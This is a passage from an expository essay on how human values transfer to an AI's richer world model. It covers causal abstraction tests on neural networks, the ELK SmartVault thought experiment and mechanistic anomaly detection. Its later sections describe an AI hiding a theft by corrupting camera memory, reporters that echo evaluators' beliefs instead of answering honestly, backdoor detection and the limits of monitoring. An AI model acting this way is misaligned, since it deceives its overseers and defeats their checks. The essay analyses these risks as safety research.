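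Similarly, the new utility function agrees with the old one on the old consequences, but the theorems place no limit on the utility it assigns to the new consequence. The cellar could be worth 1, 0.5 or −1,000. This theory therefore gives no specific utility for the cellar, whereas de Blanc's method gives one with little to support it.

Karni and Vierø acknowledge that the theory does not predict the probability of the new events, but deny that this is a serious limitation. Standard Bayesian theory doesn't prescribe a person's initial probabilities either. One infers them from the person's choices, and could do the same after the discovery. This is a fair reply for a person who has made the discovery, but it doesn't help an AI acting for people who haven't, since they have no preferences about the cellar from which to infer probabilities.

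Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, show that a person can calculate all the new probabilities if the results of different acts are statistically independent, like the payouts of separate slot machines, and the person knows how likely the new act is to produce each consequence. If the new act has a 10% chance of one consequence and a 90% chance of the other, an old state with probability 0.4 splits into parts with probabilities 0.04 and 0.36. Independence often fails, however. For example, whether someone contracts HIV from a shared needle and whether they contract it from unprotected sex both depend on how common the virus is. For an AI that already has a detailed model, the probabilities are the easier half of the problem because it can get them from that model, but the value of the new consequence is still missing.

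Even the part that Karni and Vierø do settle, the ratios between old probabilities, is open to dispute. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson distinguish *refinement*, which splits old possibilities into finer ones, from *expansion*, which adds possibilities outside the old list. Suppose you are wondering whether the film at the local cinema is in French or German, and whether it is a thriller or a comedy. Realising that it could be a drama is an expansion. Realising that its language could be easy or difficult is a refinement. If you think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and you associate easy language with thrillers, you can rationally respond to the second realisation by changing the old ratio, so that a thriller becomes more likely relative to a comedy.

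A defender could say that awareness first grew, leaving the ratio unchanged, and that an ordinary inference then changed it. Steele and Stefánsson find this division unmotivated, since only the growth in awareness prompts the inference. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) instead divides the process into revising the set of possibilities and then extending beliefs to the new set. Roussos argues that nobody can properly state a rule such as reverse Bayesianism without a theory of the first stage.

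Some philosophers try to prepare for expansion by adding a catch-all possibility, "something else", to the list from the start. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that people can make sense of a possibility whose content they cannot specify. In the corridor, a catch-all is also difficult in practice, because a designer who added "somewhere else" to the old model as a fifth state would have to say where "left" and "right" lead from there, what the sensor reports and how much the state is worth.

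These theories are mainly about belief. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson explicitly take a person's basic values as given, and Karni and Vierø assume that the ranking of the old consequences stays the same after the discovery. That assumption can fail for values too. Perhaps people wanted the robot at the right end because they thought it would be out of the way there. Once they learn that the cell has a hatch in its floor, they may prefer the robot to stand somewhere else. A defender of the theory could reply that the real consequence was always being out of the way, and that "at the right end" was a poor description of it. But the robot's utility function contains only the poor description, and both de Blanc's map and reverse Bayesianism carry it over unchanged.

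## Editing the inside of a neural network to test a human-level account of it

The corridor has so few cells that one can inspect every state of both models, but a neural network can have billions of internal variables. Researchers who use causal abstraction to learn how a network works treat it as the fine model and a short, readable algorithm as the human's model. They then check whether edits to the network have the effects that the algorithm predicts. This work is part of *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of the computations inside neural networks.

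The interventions in these experiments are edits a researcher makes to a network's internals, not actions an AI takes in the world, so they bear on unmapped actions only by analogy. Still, a network is a good place to test the theory because a researcher can set any internal variable exactly and rerun the network as often as necessary, which is impossible with a patient or an economy.

### Copying part of one run into another

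*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. In the human's account, the intermediate sum S1 is x + y, and the total is S1 + z. Of the network's three hidden units, H1 and H3 both hold x + y, and H2 holds z. The output is H1 + H2, so H3 has no effect on it. The hypothesis is that H1 plays the role of S1.

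The basic experiment is called an *interchange intervention*:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3). H1 is 3 and the output is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, such as (4, 5, 6), and record H1, which is 9.
3. Run it on the base input again while holding H1 at 9. The output is now 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Make the same change in the human's account, by setting S1 to 4 + 5 and leaving z at 3. The account also gives 12.

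If the researcher had guessed that H3 plays the role of S1, the third step would have given 6 and the guess would have failed. An older method, *probing*, trains a second model to read information from the network's units. A probe would read x + y from H3 as easily as from H1, although H3 has no effect on the network's output.

### An experiment on a language model

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to BERT, an early language model that they had trained to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The dataset's labels come from a logical procedure that works out how each pair of matching phrases is related, such as "baker" and "angry baker", and then combines the results. This procedure served as the human's model. BERT got 88.5% of the test examples right, while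 an LSTM, an older kind of network, got 46.3%. The researchers wanted to know whether BERT did better because it had learned something like the procedure.

They took 1,000 examples that the network labelled correctly. For each phrase relation and each place in the network that might hold it, they tried every ordered pair of examples as base and source, which makes a million swaps. Because they didn't expect every swap to agree with the procedure, they looked for the largest set of examples in which a swap between any two members, in either direction, gave the predicted label. At least one swap in the set had to change the label, so that a location with no effect couldn't pass.

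For almost every phrase relation, BERT had such a set containing a significant share of the 1,000 examples. The LSTM's sets were much smaller. In BERT, for instance, the relation between the two object phrases fitted best at a single position in the fourth layer. The swaps were much more selective than probes, which detected the same information at nearly every position tested.

This is good evidence that BERT partly follows the procedure. But searching for the largest consistent set is somewhat like the repairs to the flat, because it keeps only the examples on which the human's account is right. So Geiger and colleagues limit their explanation of BERT to those examples.

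### An average score and a worst-case error

Later studies usually report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network and the human's account give the same output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define it as

accuracy = probability that output of τ(M_L(i)) = output of M_H(ω(i))

where i is drawn at random from the interventions for which ω is defined. (The interventions include the choice of input, so there is no separate context.) An intervention without a counterpart cannot lower the score, because the definition gives it no weight.

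The error measure that Beckers and colleagues propose for approximate abstraction is more pessimistic. Using d for a distance between states of the human's model, it is

error = min over τ_U of [ max over contexts u and allowed interventions i of d( τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) ) ]

This is the worst case described earlier, using the translation of contexts that makes it smallest. The researcher chooses d to suit the purpose and can give a variable zero weight. In the paper's example, one researcher cares about predictions of height but not gender, and another cares about the reverse.

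The 2025 paper treats the accuracy score as a special case of approximate abstraction that scores each swap as right or wrong and averages the results. An average can hide a rare, large error that the worst case would reveal. But the worst case covers only the allowed interventions, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory doesn't specify which interventions to evaluate.

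### Internal values that no swap tries

Every copied value comes from running the network on a real input. The adding network has 1,000 possible inputs and therefore a million swaps at H1, but these set H1 to only 19 values, the whole numbers from 0 to 18, though H1 could be any real number. Likewise, the million swaps at one position in BERT use at most 1,000 different internal vectors.

The 2025 paper has a similar example that can be checked completely. It is a hand-built network that judges whether two pairs of shapes match in the same way (both equal or both unequal). With three shapes and four positions, there are 81 inputs. The human's account has one variable for each pair, and replacing both at once allows 81³ = 531,441 swaps. The account predicts every result correctly. Yet the four units that compare the first pair take at most nine settings across these tests, because there are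 only nine possible pairs.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call such tests *input-restricted*. Their definition also allows values that result from an earlier swap, as long as every value traces back to real inputs. Lorenz and Tull define *interchange abstraction* as a relation between models that agree on such swaps. It is weaker than constructive abstraction, which requires the models to agree for every setting of the matched groups.

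Adding a unit to the adding network shows what the weaker relation can miss. The unit stays at zero while H1 is 18 or less and adds 100 × (H1 − 18) to the output when H1 is larger. No input makes H1 exceed 18, so the unit never becomes active in a swap. The networks with and without this unit are both 100% accurate. The table compares them on the base input (1, 2, 3).

| Value of H1 | Human's account | Original network | Network with the extra unit |
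|---|---|---|---|
| 3, as usual | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 9, copied from (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 9.5 | none | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 19 | none | 22 | 122 |

Now suppose the state map rounds every value to the nearest one the human's account allows. It maps H1 to at most 18 and the output to at most 27, so H1←19 has the counterpart S1←18. If the allowed list contains only swaps, the worst-case error in the final total is 0 for both networks. Adding H1←19 raises it to 1 for the original network and to 9 for the one with the extra unit. Both networks are still 99.9% accurate when tested on the million swaps plus H1←19 once on each of the 1,000 inputs.

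### States with no human-level description

The earlier definitions required the state map τ to describe every state of the AI's model, so valuing by outcome always gave a number, however poor. Both papers by Geiger and colleagues drop this requirement, and the 2025 paper gives flexibility as the reason. In the adding network, H1 = 9.5 has no description because S1 must be a whole number, and the output of 12.5 has none either. If U is defined on the totals that the human's account allows, this edit has no value by action or by outcome.

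The case H1 = 19 is less clear-cut. The original network outputs 22, an ordinary total, but the state as a whole has no description because S1 cannot be 19. A utility function could still be applied if it depends only on the output, but not if it also depends on the intermediate sum.

A gap in the state map is easy to notice, like a gap in the intervention map. De Blanc's method had to give the cellar some value between 0 and 1, whereas a partial map could have left it without one. But these maps leave almost all states undescribed. In the BERT experiment, the map for an intermediate relation covers only the exact vectors that the dataset's examples produce at the chosen position. A vector that differs from one of these in the last decimal place has no description, even if the network processes both in the same way. An AI that stopped at every undescribed state would stop almost everywhere,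 and widening the map would mean guessing how to describe states that nobody has tested.

### When an edit creates an unnatural state

Although the copied value comes from a real input, the swap may put the network in a state that no input produces. In the adding network, H1 and H3 are equal for every input, but a researcher can set H1 to 9 and leave H3 at 3. This mismatch is harmless because nothing depends on H3.

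Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, study how often interventions put a network into states it doesn't normally reach, and when this matters. They give a geometric reason to expect such states. Suppose a network's normal states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes contains the result of every such swap.

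Grant and colleagues also measured the effect of three common editing methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared edited and normal states using the *earth mover's distance*, roughly the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. With all three methods, the edited states were further from the normal ones than a comparison sample of normal states was. The researchers don't conclude that earlier results from these methods are wrong, because some departures are harmless. If a state moves in a direction that doesn't affect the next layer, as with H3, the network's output stays the same.

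A harmful departure can produce false support for an account. Suppose a network decides by the sign of h1 − h2 + ½h3 + ½h4. In normal operation h1 and h2 are always equal and cancel, so only h3 and h4 matter. The state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives +1 and the state (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Copying only h2 from the second state into the first produces (1, 3, 1, 1), which gives −1. A researcher who believed that h2 determined the decision would count this as a success, although h2 normally has no influence. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical networks, but they show that edits can also activate units that are inactive on every normal input, such as the extra unit in the adding network.

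An edit like this may do damage only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues constructed another circuit in which an edit activates a normally silent unit and changes the predicted class from B to A, as the researcher intended. But if a separate input, v, exceeds 0.75, the edited circuit predicts a third class, C. Without the edit, v would have to exceed 1.25 to produce C. If all the tests used values of v below 0.75, the edit would look successful. Ruling out every such effect would require testing all possible contexts, which Grant and colleagues consider infeasible.

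A partial remedy is to train the editing method with an added term that pulls each edited state towards the average of normal states with the same human-level description. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this term made the edited states more normal without reducing accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, one method was trained only to get the right outputs and another only on a version of the new term. The first method's edited states were more than four times as far from normal states (0.032 compared with 0.007), although the two methods had almost the same accuracy (99.7% and 99.9%).

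The difference did matter when Grant and colleagues fitted the method to some of the classes and tested it on others. Larger distances in training were associated with lower accuracy in testing, and distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. They caution that reducing the distance lowers the risk of activating hidden units but does not eliminate it.

### Fitting an account to an untrained network

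So far we have assumed that the researcher knows which units to swap. In most networks, a single unit helps represent several concepts, so methods such as *distributed alignment search* learn a mapping from the network's internal state to new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates, then map the result back. The mapping is usually linear, such as a rotation, but the definition of abstraction doesn't require this, and some evidence suggests that networks store certain information non-linearly.

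Sutter and colleagues prove that the test is almost uninformative without a limit on how complicated the translation can be. Under a few assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an input-restricted abstraction of any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always lead to different internal states, and that at each layer every possible output has some internal state that produces it. The first assumption lets a sufficiently complicated translation identify the input behind each state, and the second lets it map every edited state to one that produces the required output. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the translation performs.

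Sutter and colleagues' experiments go further than their theorem, since they include networks that cannot solve the task. In one task, a language model is given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to continue with "Juana". In the human's account, the model first determines the order in which the names appear and then picks the name. Sutter and colleagues tested this account on Pythia models, a family of small language models, before training, when their weights were still random. With a flexible non-linear translation, accuracy on held-out swaps was 100%. The version with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible translation gave nearly perfect accuracy on the swaps throughout training.

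A defender of the method can reply that the theorem relies on an extreme form of overfitting and doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a translation from limited data. The experiments weaken this reply, but they don't undermine results from linear translations in the same way. On the Pythia model, linear translations came close to perfect accuracy only after the model was fully trained. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs a further assumption about how networks store information, and that nobody has a principled way to choose one. For human values, the danger is that a sufficiently flexible translation could make an AI's model appear to contain any human concept.

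### Learning the coarse model from the network

All these tests require someone to propose an account first. For a network that predicts how proteins fold, there may be no such account, because people don't know how to do the task. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* gives a method for learning the coarse model from observations of the fine one alone. The method assumes that many fine variables have the same causes and effects because they act through a small number of hidden factors, much as groups of neurons may share a function. The paper proves that these factors form a causal abstraction of the original system.

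The method also needs *anchors*, fine variables each tied to only one factor, to make the factors essentially unique. Nobody has to know in advance which variables are the anchors. The researchers test the theory on simulated systems with known abstractions and examine what the method learns from a network that does arithmetic.

This could reveal variables that people would never have proposed, but it doesn't by itself transfer human values. U is defined on the human's model, and a learned factor may not correspond to anything in that model. Somebody would still have to connect the factors to what people care about, the same difficulty that arose when adding a missing variable that nobody has named.

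### From edits to actions

Some of these findings have little bearing on actions in the world. For example, the distances that Grant and colleagues measured don't show how often an unmapped action is harmful. The point about coverage, however, applies equally whether the fine model describes a network or a hospital.

The gap may matter more for an AI's actions because, as with the thermostat, the AI chooses them for their effects, while a researcher takes swaps from a dataset. Suppose a program can set H1 to any number from 0 to 20 and gets a higher reward for a larger output. In both versions of the adding network, it will set H1 to 20, a value that did not occur in any of the million swaps. With z = 3, the output is 23 in the original network and 223 in the one with the extra unit.

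Grant and colleagues' remedy, keeping edits close to normal states, is also harder to apply to actions. A researcher loses little by it, because the edits are meant to explain the network's normal behaviour. An AI that kept to ordinary states of the world would avoid some dangerous actions, but it might also never take useful and unusual ones, such as clearing the tar from a smoker's lungs.

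## A guarded diamond and a theft that the guard's model cannot describe

An AI that protects something from inventive thieves cannot always keep to ordinary actions, because the thieves may use unusual ones. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a thought experiment about such a guard in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which they wrote at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend.

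The SmartVault is a building that holds a diamond. Its owner can't work all its sensors and actuators, so an AI does. A trained predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, and the AI searches for the sequence whose footage they would judge best. Some sequences are easy to follow, such as closing a door in front of a robber. Many are far too complicated to follow and have no counterpart in the owner's model of the world. One of these might save the diamond, while another might produce the same footage by replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera.

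Judging by the footage means valuing by only one part of the outcome. The state map τ would have to give the diamond's location, but nobody has written τ down for this case. Christiano and colleagues accept that more cameras would help, but they don't want to rely on an arms race between the owner and the owner's AI. They propose instead to train a *reporter*, an addition to the predictor that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

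### Two reporters that agree until the camera is wrong

Christiano and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space. People might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The *direct translator* searches the predictor's points for the diamond and reports the matching human-level value. It computes τ, so using its answers amounts to valuing by outcome.

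The *human simulator* takes only the action sequence and the footage from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. This is closer to valuing by action because the reasoning uses the human's model, although the footage is an extra input.

The two reporters differ when the AI exploits something that people don't know. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that uses a fact about transistors to corrupt a computer's memory, under conditions that look innocent to a person. The table gives each reporter's answer to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

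| What happens | Footage | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI locks the doors and the robber gives up | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Somebody visibly tapes a photograph over the lens | Diamond | No | No |
| The AI corrupts the camera's memory and the robber takes the diamond | Diamond | No | Yes |

The memory attack has no counterpart in the human's model, but anyone can understand that the diamond is gone. If U is 1 when the diamond is safe and 0 otherwise, the direct translator gives the attack a value of 0. The human simulator gives it a value of 1, the same value it gives to locking the doors.

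### Why training may produce the wrong reporter

The obvious training method is to collect cases in which people are sure what happened and reward correct answers. Both reporters would get all of these right. If the labelers make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces them.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They consider training strategies that depend only on behaviour and do not favour any one fully capable agent over another. If the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it, such a strategy may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of answering honestly. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable agent simulates it. The proof assumes that the AI and the developers share the same variables,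 so the difficulty arises even when nothing is missing from the human's model. They leave open what an honest answer would be when a question concerns a variable that maps to nothing in the AI's model.

Christiano and colleagues had already tried several approaches to the problem. A person could operate the vault and try to fool other people, then label the results correctly. AI assistants could teach people more science. Both methods improve the labels, but a reporter that simulates the best-informed human will still miss an attack that relies on physics no human has learned. People could also adopt whichever model predicts best, but that model might have no variable for "diamond".

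Another approach is to penalise complicated reporters. The simulator has to contain the human's whole model, while the translator needs only a dictionary. But the dictionary can get longer as the AI's model grows, while the human's model stays the same size, so at some point the penalty favours the simulator. One idea in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of worlds with identical footage, one with a safe diamond and one with a hacked camera. The simulator has to give the same answers in both, so one could reward reporters whose answers differ. But answers that differ aren't necessarily about the diamond.

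None of these methods works in every case that Christiano and colleagues could imagine, which is the standard they set. Christiano nevertheless thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that some method meets it.

### What the reporter should say when the models do not match

Christiano and colleagues use *ontology mismatch* for cases where an AI's variables don't correspond to people's. An AI might model the world as atoms while people think in terms of solid objects, though the researchers consider such a deep physical mismatch unlikely. An AI might also predict how society behaves using principles that never mention individual people. The researchers worry most about messy mismatches, in which the AI's variables are neither clearly finer nor clearly coarser than people's.

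The reporter doesn't have to explain everything it leaves untranslated. It only has to answer questions that already mean something to people and have a clear answer. Suppose tiny machines control part of Bob's brain. Alice asks him for a random number, and the machines make him say 7. The reporter may attribute this to chance, since people had no better explanation of a random choice. If Alice asks for the capital of France and the machines make him say "Paris", the reporter must not claim that Bob learned it at school, but it may say that the cause is beyond human understanding.

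The two ways for Bob to say "Paris" end in the same words, so a state map τ that records only the words cannot distinguish them. To do so, τ must also record something about how the state came about, at least whether the usual cause produced it. In the election and cholesterol examples, describing the final state was enough.

### The danger argument

The vault suggests a general argument that unmapped actions are dangerous:

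1. The AI has options with no counterpart in the human's model.
2. Carrying human values over to the AI's model gives these options no value, or a default value.
3. The planner ranks them anyway.
4. Harmful options are common among them.

If all four hold, the AI will sometimes choose a harmful option because nothing in its values counts against it.

The safest premise is that such options exist. Only about 1.5 in a million interventions on a group of 33 votes had a counterpart, and automated searches have found options outside the designer's model in real hardware. As before, it matters what the AI can actually change. In a comment on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, says he expects an AI's concepts to resemble ours fairly well where they serve pure prediction, as with electrons, and less well for "affordances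 and actions". If so, the intervention map will have more gaps than the state map, which is a reason to prefer valuing by outcome.

The premise about values is true when actions are valued directly, but false when they are valued by their outcomes. Valuing by outcome gives the memory attack a value of 0 if τ is correct. Another form of the premise is true if training has produced a human simulator in place of τ, because the attack then gets a high score, or if U omits the harm, as it did for the moth and the native plants.

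Whether the planner ranks an option that has no value depends on its code. It could skip the option or stop. A careless program might store a missing value as 0, which is the lowest possible score if U runs from 0 to 1, but the highest if U is minus the total energy of a load. Valuing by outcome gives every option a number, so the planner ranks them all and this premise holds trivially.

The claim that harmful options are common is the weakest of the four if it means common among all unmapped options, since most of those are as harmless as moving a speck of dust. The argument needs only the narrower claim that harmful options are common among those with the highest scores. Suppose the AI can choose among a million complicated plans. Thirty of them stop the robber, 70 lose the diamond but fake the footage, and the rest visibly fail. A plan picked at random has a 0.007% chance of being a fake.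 A planner that relies on the human simulator gives the top score to both the 30 and the 70, so if it breaks ties at random, it picks a fake 70% of the time. A planner that relies on the direct translator picks one of the 30 that stop the robber.

The numbers are invented, but there is reason to expect this pattern. Christiano and colleagues point out that when somebody replaces a scene with moving pictures, it still looks normal "only because someone somewhere did additional work". Random interference would rarely produce convincing footage of a diamond, but a search for good footage does that additional work.

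When actions are valued by their outcomes, the argument's second premise is therefore false, and the argument fails as stated. A narrower argument still holds. The AI has options whose outcomes the state map τ or the utility function U gets wrong, and a strong search will tend to find the ones that these errors overvalue. A missing counterpart is still a reason for suspicion, because people are less likely to have checked τ and U on the results of actions they have never thought of.

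### Values about things inside the human's model

It is difficult for τ to be right about the things people value, and Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. In *The Pointers Problem*, an AI learns what a person wants by showing him pictures of two possible worlds and asking him to rank them. A genocide is under way in a distant country in one of the worlds, but the pictures don't show it. The person ranks the worlds about equally, although he would much prefer the one without the genocide. Wentworth concludes that human values are a function of variables in the human's model, and that the person infers these variables rather than observing them directly.

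This supports valuing by outcome over judging footage. It also makes τ harder to find, because a variable in a person's model may not correspond to anything in the AI's model. For instance, someone might believe that their dead ancestors are still around as ghosts and want them to be happy. If the AI's model has no ghosts, it has no variable for their mood that τ could use, and the person would have to decide what to want instead.

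Wentworth expects most human concepts to carry over to a strong AI's model. Yudkowsky expects otherwise, and Wentworth puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right at about 10–20%. If so, Wentworth would find a 99% probability of catastrophe reasonable. *Natural Latents* (2025) makes the mathematical case for optimism by giving conditions under which one agent's hidden variable must be a function of another's.

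Let Alice and Bob have models that give the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each model explains the observations by a hidden variable, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob. Alice's variable is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λᴬ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Λᴬ accounts for everything they share.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λᴬ, and so does X₂ alone.

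If Λᴬ is natural, it is a function of every Λᴮ that satisfies mediation. Λᴮ must carry whatever information the two observations share, and by redundancy that includes the value of Λᴬ. The converse also holds, provided Λᴬ satisfies mediation. Bob might use X₁ or X₂ as his hidden variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable can be a function of each only if it satisfies redundancy. So naturality is the only way for Alice to guarantee a translation whatever model Bob has. If mediation and redundancy hold approximately, so does the translation.

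Let X₁ and X₂ be the footage from two cameras in the vault, each with its own random flicker. While the cameras work, either one shows whether the diamond is there, and nothing else links them. "The diamond is there" is then a natural variable in the owner's model. If an AI model predicts the same footage and has a hidden variable that explains what the cameras share, the diamond's presence must be a function of that variable.

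Suppose the AI learns the memory attack, and the diamond is gone in half of the cases in which the cameras show it. Either camera then leaves a full bit of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there, so redundancy fails and the theorem no longer guarantees a translation for the fact that the owner cares about. It does guarantee one for "the cameras show a diamond", which is what the human simulator reports, because each camera determines that variable and the variable accounts for everything the cameras share.

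The theorem concerns one fixed set of probabilities for the observations and does not mention interventions, so we have to check its conditions again for each new action. They still hold if the AI saves the diamond with a shutter made of an alloy unknown to people, because the cameras keep working. The theorem therefore covers new ways of reaching ordinary outcomes, such as the changed vote or the cleared tar, but not actions that cut the link between what people care about and their evidence for it.

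### Learning values from people with mistaken beliefs

Human feedback can still be informative when people are wrong about what happened, if we know what they believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If we know they thought the hand had grasped the ball, we can treat their approval as approval of grasping.

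Lang and Forré assume that people judge events by a list of features and give each feature a weight. Let λ(ξ) be the features that a course of events ξ really has, ε(o) the features that people believe in after an observation o, and R the weights. Then

true value = ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩ and feedback = ⟨ε(o), R⟩

where the brackets mean multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up. Take two features for the vault, "diamond kept" and "door damaged". People give 10 points to a clip in which they believe the diamond is safe and the door intact, and 7 to one in which they believe the diamond is safe and the door damaged. The weights must be 10 and −3. If the first clip came from the memory attack, its true features are 0 and 0, and its true value is 0 and not 10.

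This works if the beliefs people form are varied enough to determine every weight that matters. Lang and Forré call such a belief model *complete*. If every clip had shown an intact door, those beliefs would not determine the weight for a damaged door.

Nobody has a list of the features people use, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. One belief model *covers* another if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the other can. They prove that any complete model that covers the true one can replace it. Coverage holds if a linear map turns the specified features into the human ones in a way that fits people's beliefs about what they see. Researchers could therefore start from a long list of features, perhaps ones found inside a large AI model, without knowing which combinations people care about. The proposal is preliminary, and Lang and Forré have not tested it.

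Because the method assigns values to whole courses of events, it needs no counterpart for the AI's action, but it does need the true features λ, which amount to the state map. A longer list of features makes coverage easier but completeness harder, because there are more weights to determine. Suppose the AI could stop robbers with a gas that harms the guards' lungs years later. The list may well include the gas, but if no clip ever led people to believe the gas was present, their feedback doesn't determine its weight. At least the mathematics leaves this weight undetermined, whereas de Blanc's map would have assigned a number.

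### Refusing, assuming the worst and asking

A designer who doubts that τ or U is right can make the AI cautious about unmapped actions. The simplest rule is to refuse them. Christiano and colleagues consider avoiding systems that choose incomprehensible plans, but they object that somebody will build such systems if they work much better. If the rule applies to every step and nine steps in ten have a counterpart, a 20-step plan passes only 12% of the time, assuming the steps are independent. If most fine-grained actions are unmapped, almost nothing passes, and the vault's AI can do little more than lock doors. The rule is also vulnerable to the redescription that let the AI rewrite a ballot by setting all 33 votes.

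Another rule gives every unmapped action the lowest value in U. This differs little from refusal as long as some mapped action has a better value. If the best plan that people can follow saves the diamond 60% of the time and an unmapped one would save it 99% of the time, either rule loses 39 more diamonds in every 100 than the unmapped plan would. The rules differ when every mapped plan is sure to fail, because all options then score 0 and the AI has no reason to avoid an unmapped one. That is not cautious if the unmapped plan might kill the guards, which, like the cellar, is worse than any outcome U covers.

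Asking a human about each unmapped action avoids a blanket rule, but people's time is limited. If an AI takes 1,000 such actions a day and each question takes two minutes to answer, people would spend about 33 hours a day answering. The person also has to understand the question. They can understand "May I do something that loses the diamond?" but not "May I run this sequence?", and the AI can ask the first question only if it reports the outcome honestly. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that even optimists about monitoring expect it to fail once people can't recognise malicious behaviour when somebody points it out to them.

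Better explanations could help, but Christiano and colleagues warn that an AI that can explain why a protein folds as it does might take much more compute to train than one that only predicts the fold. They suggest postponing value judgements that people can't yet make. A person judges only what happens over the next day, such as whether she was safe and had enough to eat, and leaves the harder questions to the future self she trusts most, who can also postpone them. This would let people's values grow to cover new outcomes, which a fixed U can't do. It depends on the AI keeping people safe in the meantime and telling them honestly whether it has.

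### Flagging an unusual mechanism

A more selective precaution is to check how an outcome came about. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, written by Christiano in 2022, starts from many trusted cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is there. One first finds an explanation of how the predictor predicts that footage, which might involve light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. When the predictor again forecasts a diamond on camera, one checks whether the same explanation applies. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the footage is unchanged but the old explanation fails, because the atoms did not stay in place.

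This approach suits unmapped actions well because nobody has to describe the new mechanism in human terms. People only need to know that the usual one was not at work, as with the machines in Bob's brain. Unlike refusal, it doesn't penalise an action just because people have no word for it, since the explanation already includes any unmapped action that the AI routinely took in the trusted cases.

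The check detects novelty rather than harm, so harmless events can also set off the alarm. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, describes a robber who attacks with a swarm of nanobots. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond drops back into place. The diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason. Matolcsi suspects that even a robber with a new type of drill would set off the alarm, while others at ARC expect false alarms only in stranger cases. Matolcsi adds that the disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has a working algorithm.

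ARC's proposed repair relies on half-finished tampering leaving inconsistent evidence. Deleting half of an honest AI's actions may let the robber get the diamond, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. Deleting half of a tampering AI's actions may leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. Matolcsi thinks the idea is clever but sees several problems. A plan of 20 actions has over a million subsets to test, although a good search might not need them all. An AI that hires people to do the tampering may leave no half-finished state. And if the robber tampers with the cameras, an honest AI that defends only half of them will also leave inconsistent evidence, so the test flags an honest defence.

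Experiments have so far used easier cases. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) studied "quirky" language models, which were trained to behave normally in some contexts and anomalously in others. They trained detectors on easy, correctly labelled examples, but none worked across all models and tasks. In *MAD research update 2*, by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, detection on tasks other than arithmetic was much worse for one model than for another trained in the same way. Detection worked well only where the internal states for the two kinds of context were far apart. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), current tools can identify which internal features are active, but not which mechanisms are.

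Results on *backdoors*, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a network, are better. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, measure how far a set of trusted examples can account for a network's output, and flag the output if they cannot. On image networks, their method averaged 0.93 on a standard score of defence effectiveness across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. It also outperformed earlier methods on several kinds of backdoor in language models, including models altered to hide the backdoor from detectors. ARC had proposed backdoors as a clean first test because they give a network two distinct mechanisms. But attackers add backdoors deliberately, while a planner's new way of saving or losing a diamond may use much the same machinery as its old ones.

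ARC has recently done little work on anomaly detection because Christiano thinks the bottleneck is finding explanations of a network's behaviour at all. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

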